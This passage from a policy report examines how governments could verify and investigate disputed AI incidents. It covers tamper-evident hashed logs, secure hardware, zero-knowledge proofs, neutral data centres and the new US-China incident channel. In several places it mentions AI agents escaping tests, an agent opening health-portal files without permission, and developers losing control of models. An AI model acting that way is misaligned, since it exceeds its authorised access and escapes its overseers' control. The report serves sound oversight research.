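The FBI withheld some of its evidence about the Sony hack to protect its sources. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, describe the same problem in nuclear politics, where states often want to expose other states' violations but hold back to protect their sources. They argue that an international organisation can ease this problem if it can analyse the intelligence and act on it without circulating it widely.

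In February 1993, the United States showed satellite photographs of two suspect North Korean sites to the IAEA's board in a closed session. Carnegie and Carson found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing is more direct evidence for their argument, because governments may have had other reasons to stop building secret facilities.

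Secrecy also gives states that supply intelligence some leverage over the organisation, and it prevents the accused from answering evidence it hasn't seen. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing critical to arms control but risky for both the intelligence agencies and the organisation. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the UN replaced the inspection body that December.

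Intelligence is therefore most useful to a joint review as a lead. If C's spies learn which server the broker rented, C can direct investigators to it, and they may find records they can show to B. B can then dispute the records without learning C's source.

A confidential finding may also do less damage than a public one. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can weaken international rules by showing how often states break them and by making each violation look more threatening. If C announced that B's agents had entered forty foreign ports, other governments might conclude that everyone does this and send their own agents.

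AI incidents also involve company secrets. The most valuable are usually a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Logs may also contain customers' private conversations or reveal how the company detects misuse. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that developers generally let outside evaluators ask a model questions but not inspect its weights, training data or algorithms. Reviewers of the crane collision would rarely need the weights, since the session records show what the agent did. They would need access to a running copy of the model only if they wanted to repeat part of the session.

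### Managed access

Managed access means arranging an inspection so that inspectors can answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists ways to do this. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample tests to checking for banned chemicals. Inspectors can choose a set number of buildings at random. If the state keeps them out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way.

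Britain and Norway tried to automate part of such an inspection. From 2007 they worked on a device that measured the radiation from a sealed container and showed only a green or red light. An inspector could learn whether the container held weapons-grade plutonium without learning anything about the weapon's design. The two countries designed the device together because the inspector had to trust that the host had not rigged it, and the host had to trust that the device kept no measurements.

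In the port case, reviewers could sit at a computer in the company's office and search only the broker's account, with other customers' names hidden. They could take away only a copy of the commands sent to the port. But they would not know to ask about a missing file, whereas an inspector who sees a cover over a machine can ask what is underneath. If the search found no commands, reviewers could not tell from the result whether the agent had sent none or someone had deleted them.

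### Private talks and shared measurements

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles and set up the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance. Neither country could publish the commission's proceedings without the other's consent.

In 1973 and 1974, American monitoring suggested that Soviet forces were using a radar from the SA-5 air-defence system to track ballistic missiles in flight. The treaty banned testing air-defence equipment for that purpose. When the United States raised this, Soviet officials replied that they had run no such test and that the treaty allowed the use of radars for safety and measurement at test ranges. Soon afterwards, the Americans saw that the activity had stopped. Because the exchange was private, the Soviet Union could change its behaviour without appearing to admit a violation.

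The commission had no inspectors and didn't decide who was right. It was useful mainly because the Americans could watch the test ranges themselves and see whether anything changed. It still couldn't settle every dispute. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty. A similar commission for AI would find it harder to check a government's claim that it had stopped its agents, because satellites can't show what a server is doing.

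The network that monitors for nuclear tests gives every member the same measurements. The 1996 test-ban treaty has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it, but more than 300 of its monitoring stations and laboratories already operate. They record tremors, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. The data go to a centre in Vienna, and member governments can obtain the raw data and the centre's analysis. The centre lists events but leaves governments to decide whether each one was a nuclear test.

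In August 1997, when the network was still under construction, American officials suspected that a small tremor was a secret Russian nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago where they had noticed activity. Outside seismologists used recordings from stations in several countries to place the tremor beneath the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. In November the CIA said the tremor was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the site. The United States had changed its assessment without Russia having to open the site.

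An underground explosion shakes the ground in many countries, so the accused can't control all the evidence, but an AI agent's commands may pass through only a few companies' machines. Governments could share recordings from decoy servers set up to attract attackers, but an agent aimed at one port would probably never touch those servers.

### The joint study of COVID-19's origins

In January and February 2021, an international team spent four weeks in Wuhan studying the origins of COVID-19 with Chinese scientists. The World Health Organization and China jointly organised the study, with 17 experts on each side. The international experts asked for anonymous records of each of the 174 known cases from December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said they received mostly summaries. Liang Wannian, the head of the Chinese team, replied that the experts had seen the relevant data in China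 but that Chinese law barred them from copying some of it or taking it abroad.

The report came out on 30 March and called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The same day, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory explanation needed further investigation. Fourteen governments, including the United States and Britain, criticised the lack of access to complete, original data. In July China rejected a plan for further work that included laboratory audits. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international experts, later told Danish television that his Chinese colleagues had agreed to mention a laboratory accident only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

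In 2025 a WHO advisory group said that the available evidence suggested that the virus came from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the necessary information. The joint study shows that including members from both sides can't make a finding convincing if one side controls the data. Even the head of the WHO, which had helped to organise the study, treated its finding as provisional.

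Patient privacy was a legitimate reason not to publish the records. The two sides could have agreed on a set of calculations, run them on the full records inside China, and released only the totals. China might have refused this too, but it could not have cited privacy so easily.

### Logs that reveal later changes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces hashes of 256 ones and zeros. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A company can therefore publish a file's hash now, reveal the file later, and prove it is the same file.

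To do this for a whole log, the company arranges the hashes in a tree. Suppose the company in A and the port in C each record 1,048,576 log entries an hour. Each side hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. It repeats the pairing until, after 20 rounds in total, one hash remains, called the root. Each side publishes its root at the end of every hour, before anyone knows there will be a dispute.

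Months later, reviewers ask for the entry in which the agent rewrote the crane schedule. The company shows them that entry and 20 other hashes, one from each round of pairing. With H as the hash function and s₁ to s₂₀ as the 20 supplied hashes, the reviewers calculate:

h₀ = H(entry)
h₁ = H(h₀, s₁)
h₂ = H(h₁, s₂)
…
h₂₀ = H(h₁₉, s₂₀)

If h₂₀ equals the root that the company published, nobody has altered the entry since then. The 20 hashes take only 640 bytes, and the other 1,048,575 entries stay secret. The company should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, since outsiders might otherwise guess a short entry by hashing every likely possibility.

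This technique is ready to use. Web browsers already rely on public logs with the same structure to check the certificates that prove a website's identity. If OpenAI had published roots for its agents' message board every hour, where the agents couldn't alter them, METR could have checked whether anyone had edited old messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July.

But a matching root doesn't prove that the log was complete or true when the company made it. The company may have left out the session. Reviewers would still need to compare its log with the port's. Neither side could quietly rewrite its log to fit the other's, because both have already published their roots.

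In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to stop a data centre's operator from choosing what to log. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would hash all the traffic. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would have to keep the original data. If the inspectors questioned a particular hash, the operator would send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The hashes would travel over an optical cable that splits the light into two copies, so the operator could confirm that nothing else reached the inspectors.

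Inspectors wouldn't need to check everything. If an operator had misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, the chance of finding at least one false record in 3,200 random checks would be:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3200 ≈ 0.96

Random checks work well for finding a pattern of cheating but badly for finding one event. If only one of 1,048,576 records is false, 3,200 random checks have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. Reviewers of an incident would need to know which minutes of traffic to ask for, and they could learn this from the victim's logs.

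Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the full system. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their design doesn't cover hidden connections, so someone would also have to guard the building against them.

They also cite recent work in which AI models produced exactly the same output when researchers reran them on the same hardware with the same settings. If the company recorded those settings, reviewers could check whether its model wrote the commands in the log, even if they couldn't recreate the rest of the incident.

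### Secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's operating system can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how someone elsewhere can check what ran inside it. The processor signs a report that identifies the program. The person checking confirms that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the program is the expected one, and that the report isn't a copy of an old one.

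*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) writes the calculation as r = f(x, s), where f is a program anyone can read, x is a public input, s is a secret input and r is the result. The signed report contains a hash of x and r, so nobody can swap x or r afterwards.

In the port case, f could be a search program that A, B, C and the company have all inspected. The public input x would be the port's network address and the hours around the collision, and the secret input s would be the company's entire log. The result r would list the matching commands. The program should also recalculate the log's root and compare it with the published one, because the company could otherwise give it an edited log.

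Everyone would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. In a dispute between the United States and China, each side might distrust a processor made by a company from the other country. Harack thinks current secure hardware is probably good enough for work of low or medium sensitivity, such as checking commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from a determined attack by the United States or China.

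Existing hardware also has limited capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found it better suited to limited checks on a single AI chip than to certifying the training of the most advanced models, which are trained on many chips working together. This limit matters less when reviewing an incident, since searching a log takes far less computing power than training a model.

Two demonstrations suggest that organisations could start using such tools now. OpenMined, a non-profit, worked with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute to show that several organisations could inspect a piece of code and then run it on each other's private data. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) tested a confidential AI service that must declare in a signed record what it discloses. In one test, the service sent its provider an investigation report that did not repeat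 a secret. The user and the provider retrieved identical reports, whose text exactly matched the signed declaration. The record could prove what the service disclosed, but the service relied on its AI model to black out secrets, so a future report could still reveal one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that a red ball and a green ball are different colours. Ben hides the balls behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. If they repeat the test 20 times, her chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in a million. So if she is right every time, Ben can be almost certain that the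 colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

A company could use a mathematical version of this to prove that a log with a particular root contains no command to C's port. Nobody else would see the log or have to trust a chipmaker. Such proofs are practical for simple statements about records, but proving that a large AI model produced a certain output is much harder, because the proof takes far more computing power than running the model.

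The statement also has to be exact. The company might truthfully prove that no command went to the port's address, even though the agent had reached the port through a hijacked machine at another address. A statement such as "B did not intend the collision" is too vague for any calculation to prove.

### A neutral data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that rival governments could jointly build a data centre, perhaps in a neutral country, solely to check sensitive data. Nothing would enter or leave without both sides' agreement. The accused side would bring encrypted records, and the facility would compare them with hashes that the accused side had handed over earlier. The facility would then run the agreed tests and release only the results. Each government might keep the right to wipe the machines if it feared that someone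 was about to seize them.

The accuser could keep some of its tests secret too. C could bring a phrase from an intercepted message and have the facility search the broker's transcripts for it. A match would support C's intelligence without revealing to B what C had intercepted. B would reasonably fear that C might use the search to look for something else, so the two sides would have to limit the number of searches and allow only yes-or-no answers.

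Some questions may need human judgement. For these, Harack and colleagues suggest that, as a last resort, assessors could see the secret material and then live apart from most of society for a time. Few experts would volunteer for that, and a government might doubt that a former assessor would keep its secrets for years afterwards.

Governments could start building such a facility now, but its main security problems have no publicly known solution. Harack and colleagues call its feasibility a major open question for the whole field. A smaller facility that only examined logs from one incident would be easier to isolate, because it would need no internet connection and far fewer machines.

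### What is ready and what would take years

Harack and colleagues also estimated how well governments could check compliance with different kinds of agreement on AI, in 2025 and after five years of serious work.

| Agreement | Could governments check it in 2025? | After five years of work? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
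| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

The estimate for emergencies is the most relevant to AI incidents, but Harack and colleagues warn that discussion of that subject is at an early stage. They think engineers might develop and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, whereas new security features inside AI chips would take several years to become common. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that the vast majority of the methods they considered need years of research. They add that inspectors could often visit data centres instead, if governments were willing to grant access.

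Most of these proposals are designed to enforce limits on AI development. Scher and Thiergart cover locating AI chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming that test results are genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. An AI agent that closes a port might need only a handful of chips for an afternoon, and could use too little of a data centre's electricity to be noticed. Methods that record everything a chip does might still capture the agent's activity, but these are among the least developed.

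Baker and colleagues describe six approaches. The three closest to ready rely on people: protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence. The other three rely on chips or monitoring devices, and a determined government could probably get around them until the technology improves. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) draws on past cooperation to examine what the United States and China could check together.

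Interviews and whistleblowers may help most in finding out whether government officials were involved, which is hardest to establish from logs. An engineer at the company in A might say that an official from B had asked her to ignore the broker's activity. She would need protection from both her employer and B. She could be lying or mistaken, but reviewers could ask for the official's name and the date of the conversation, then look for messages or phone records that supported her account.

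## What have governments set up for AI incidents?

Governments have mostly agreed to warn each other about AI incidents and to collect reports from companies. The United States and China announced an incident channel in September 2026, but by early December they had not said publicly what would trigger a warning, who would staff the channel or whether they would share evidence. The European Union can demand documents from AI companies and test their models. None of the arrangements in the table gives anyone the power to investigate a foreign government's part in an incident.

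| Arrangement | What it provides | Can it investigate? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | Warnings between the two governments | No such power announced |
| US-China military working group | Talks on crisis communication | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | A yearly summary of existing research | No |
| OECD reporting form | A common format for voluntary reports | No |
| EU AI Act | Companies' reports to regulators | Yes, but only companies that supply AI in the EU |
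| California's frontier AI law | Large developers' reports to the state | The state can sue developers that break the law |

### The US-China incident channel

American and Chinese leaders met near San Francisco in 2023 and discussed an emergency line for AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that follow-up talks in Switzerland the next year went badly, with the Chinese delegation treating American worries about runaway AI as academic and turning the conversation to export controls. The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Trump administration seemed uninterested in continuing the talks until Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in the spring of 2026.

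On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although that was the subject China most wanted to reopen. China's account of the meeting listed AI among the topics but did not mention the proposal.

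Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later, and both governments then announced the channel. The two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, which the White House said both leaders had agreed to use. The Chinese foreign ministry described the channel as one for "AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

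The difference in names could matter later, because a government that did not want to discuss an incident could argue that the model involved was too ordinary to count as super intelligence. Many of the models that attackers connected to Artex might be ordinary enough for that argument.

Bessent described the channel again in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that either government could quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models.

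If this means that each government must warn about models made in its own country, the rule would have odd results. The United States would have had to warn China about the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers used Claude, even though Anthropic believed they worked for the Chinese government. China would have had to report attacks that criminals ran on their own copies of DeepSeek, which the company and the Chinese government might both be unable to see.

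Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks and said AI must stay under human control, but the account does not mention the incident channel. The leaders talked for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and new American limits on chip exports were also in dispute. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

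The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. This might prevent some incidents, but it would not have stopped American forces from nearly boarding the Chinese ship in the spring, because humans were making the decisions then and trusted a false report. In the same interview Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A working channel might let officials make such complaints in private. The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

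### What the governments have not settled

After the September summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government has published a deadline for replies or a promise to exchange evidence. They may have settled some of this privately.

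Specialists do not agree either on which incidents should trigger a warning between the United States and China. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the OpenAI agent that opened files on the Australian health portal had done so on a Chinese one, Washington would have had to warn Beijing under Triolo's trigger, but probably not under Chan's.

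Triolo's trigger could produce many warnings, since agents may enter systems without permission far more often than they cause harm. Chan's would produce fewer, but they might come after the harm is done.

Staffing the channel is also difficult. Triolo said both governments would first need to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot pass on warnings it does not receive. He suggested that technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators could then run the channel. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders. An official who received a report of strange commands in a military network would therefore need to know whom to alert.

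### The military working group

A separate group, the Crisis Communication and Crisis Prevention Working Group, deals with military crises. It first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which cites the South China Morning Post and a Pentagon statement. Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon official responsible for China policy, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei represented the Chinese military. They discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information promptly, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

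Before the November meeting, both governments had promised after their September summit to speed up their work on military crisis communication, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said they would finish preparing a memorandum on it. Reports of the November meeting do not mention AI, but the group could still be useful after an accident with a military drone, since officers on both sides would know whom to call.

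Having two channels could also cause confusion about which one to use. In the invented port case, C would not know on the first day whether the broker worked for B's navy. If he did, the military line would be the natural choice, but calling it would come close to an accusation.

Either line may also close when the governments most need it. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. The governments agreed to restore it in November 2023 but rarely used it afterwards.

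### The United Nations and the OECD

The UN Security Council debated AI on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, and heads of AI companies took part. The Council would have to vote separately to open an inquiry into an incident, and its permanent members disagree about how much authority the UN should have over AI. At a similar debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. China has argued that the UN should have the leading role.

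The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise existing research on the risks and benefits of AI in a yearly report, and their mandate covers only non-military uses. They could review what researchers have published about agents that escape from tests, but they can't demand a company's logs or decide who was responsible. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026.

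The OECD's common form could help B and C describe the crane collision in the same terms, but using it is voluntary. The OECD also publishes AI companies' answers about how they manage risks and incidents, under a scheme the G7 started in 2025. These answers cover a company's general practice rather than a particular event, and the OECD has no investigators to check them.

### Reporting rules in Europe and California

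The EU's AI Act comes closest to creating a power to investigate incidents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice that many of them have signed sets deadlines for a first report: two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, ask for access to its source code and fine a company that refuses.

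The company in A would have to answer the Commission if it sold its model in the EU, even if neither B nor C belonged to the EU. But the strictest deadline might not apply to the collision, because the Act refers to a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure and the port reopened after four days. The damaged cranes could count as serious harm to property instead. The company would then have fifteen days to report the incident, and the broker's records might be gone by then.

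C would have no right to see what the Commission collected. The Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement to protect it. The Act also exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission could do very little if B's navy had built its own agent.

California's law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Its thresholds are high. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law refers to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and by the time anyone could prove that, the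 thief might have been using the model for months.

### Eight criteria for an international warning

Gomez and colleagues also designed a flowchart for deciding which incidents need an international response. It has three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. The assessor works through eight criteria:

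1. **Cause.** Did AI help to cause the incident? If not, the assessor discards it.
2. **Scope.** Do existing laws exclude this field, as many exclude military AI? If so, the assessor discards it.
3. **Immediate danger.** Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the assessor escalates at once, even if nobody has been hurt.
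4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a single cluster.
5. **Harm.** What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require several countries to work together? Severe harm that also meets this criterion leads to escalation.
7. **Permanence.** Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
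8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? If so, the assessor issues an alert.

Gomez and colleagues considered 27 factors and deliberately left out intent, because assessors rarely know it at first and don't need it to decide whether governments should coordinate. International health rules similarly require countries to report certain diseases whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent would suit disputed AI incidents well, because B and C could exchange warnings about the cranes long before they agreed on what B's officials knew.

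The team tested the flowchart on ten incidents. Five led to escalation and two to an alert, and three were discarded. Anthropic's espionage case led to immediate escalation under the third criterion. Espionage is not one of the few triggers listed for that criterion, so the assessors seem to have read one of them broadly.

They discarded an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Requiring confirmation could be a problem in a dispute, because the case might fail the first criterion if B denied that an agent had moved the cranes and the assessor wasn't sure.

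The flowchart also discarded the Israeli military's reported use of two AI systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to identify targets. Its second criterion follows the exclusions in existing law, though Gomez and colleagues do not themselves propose excluding military AI. Under this criterion, the crane collision could prompt an international warning if the broker acted alone, but not if he worked for B's naval intelligence, which is the more dangerous possibility. The flowchart would probably also discard the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, although that was a near miss between two nuclear powers.

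The test is better at exposing gaps than at showing that the criteria work. The people who designed the flowchart also judged the incidents, and there was no independent list of right answers. In one case, thousands of people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The assessors escalated this case as a cluster, although it did not reach Level 4 on the written scale in any single category of harm. To do this, they had to judge that the combined harm was worse than the scale could show, and another team might not have.

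An agreed flowchart would also be useless without information about incidents. Developers usually see the first signs of an incident and have the least incentive to report it. But some influence campaigns leave no signs that developers can see. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists were the only ones to detect some state-run campaigns. The staff of an incident channel would therefore need contact with intelligence agencies as well as AI companies, which would make each government more suspicious of the other's staff.

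### Working groups and rules of the road

One proposal is a joint US-China working group on incident reports. Its members could compare reports that companies had already sent to each government, agree on what to call each type of failure, and look for weaknesses that both countries' systems share. Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. The group could meet when there was no crisis, and neither side would have to accuse the other. But it could study only the reports each government chose to bring.

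In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a different measure, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems. They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose navies had spent years following, blocking and sometimes hitting each other's ships. Under the 1972 agreement, captains had to keep clear of the other navy's formations and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. The navies also exchanged information about collisions through their attachés and met every year to review how the rules were working.

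The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement succeeded partly because both navies wanted to avoid accidents and a captain could see when another ship broke the rules. Officers could also raise complaints at the yearly meeting instead of leaving them to politicians. The agreement created no investigators and did not limit the size of either fleet.

A version for autonomous systems could set minimum distances between drones and ships, forbid drones from simulating attacks and require each side to report collisions. The rules would be hardest to apply to software, because a captain can see a drone coming too close but cannot tell whether someone ordered the approach or the program made a mistake. The agreement would also not cover an AI agent inside a port's computers, which a ship's crew cannot see.

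The working group would therefore be more useful for cyber incidents and civilian AI, and the naval model would be more useful for drones and unmanned ships. The naval model would be easier to start with because the United States and China already have related agreements, including a 1998 arrangement for maritime safety talks and a 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air. These agreements also depend on political goodwill, and China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

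### Is notification enough for now?

The main argument for stopping at notification is that the two governments might not accept more. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September summit's limited results might be close to the most their relationship could bear. Sullivan thought Chinese officials naturally saw American proposals to restrict a technology as a trap. If Washington had demanded access to Chinese logs in September, there might be no channel at all.

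Simple warnings can also be valuable. Suppose A tells C that an agent has escaped from a test and gives the internet addresses it is using. C can block those addresses within minutes, whether or not it believes the escape was an accident. A warning sent before C notices the intrusion is also fairly good evidence of good faith, because an attacker would normally want to stay hidden. Sisson argued that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

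One objection is that a warning does little once the governments disagree about what happened. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. If C finds the agent first and calls B, the channel's only effect may be that C hears B's denial sooner.

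The United States and China promised more than this in September 2015, when they agreed to respond to requests for information about malicious cyber activity, help collect electronic evidence, report back on their investigations and set up a hotline for problems with these requests. The arrangement faded within a few years, which supports McGuire's caution. But the agreement also shows that a promise to exchange evidence was once politically possible, even months after the theft of US government personnel records that many Americans blamed on China.

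A small addition to the channel could keep a later review possible without requiring one. Whenever either government sent or received a warning, it could order the companies involved to save their logs and give the other government a hash of them within a day. If the dispute got worse, the companies could show selected records to an outside expert, who could check them against the hash. Both governments would need laws that let them give this order immediately, and they would have to agree in advance which records to save.
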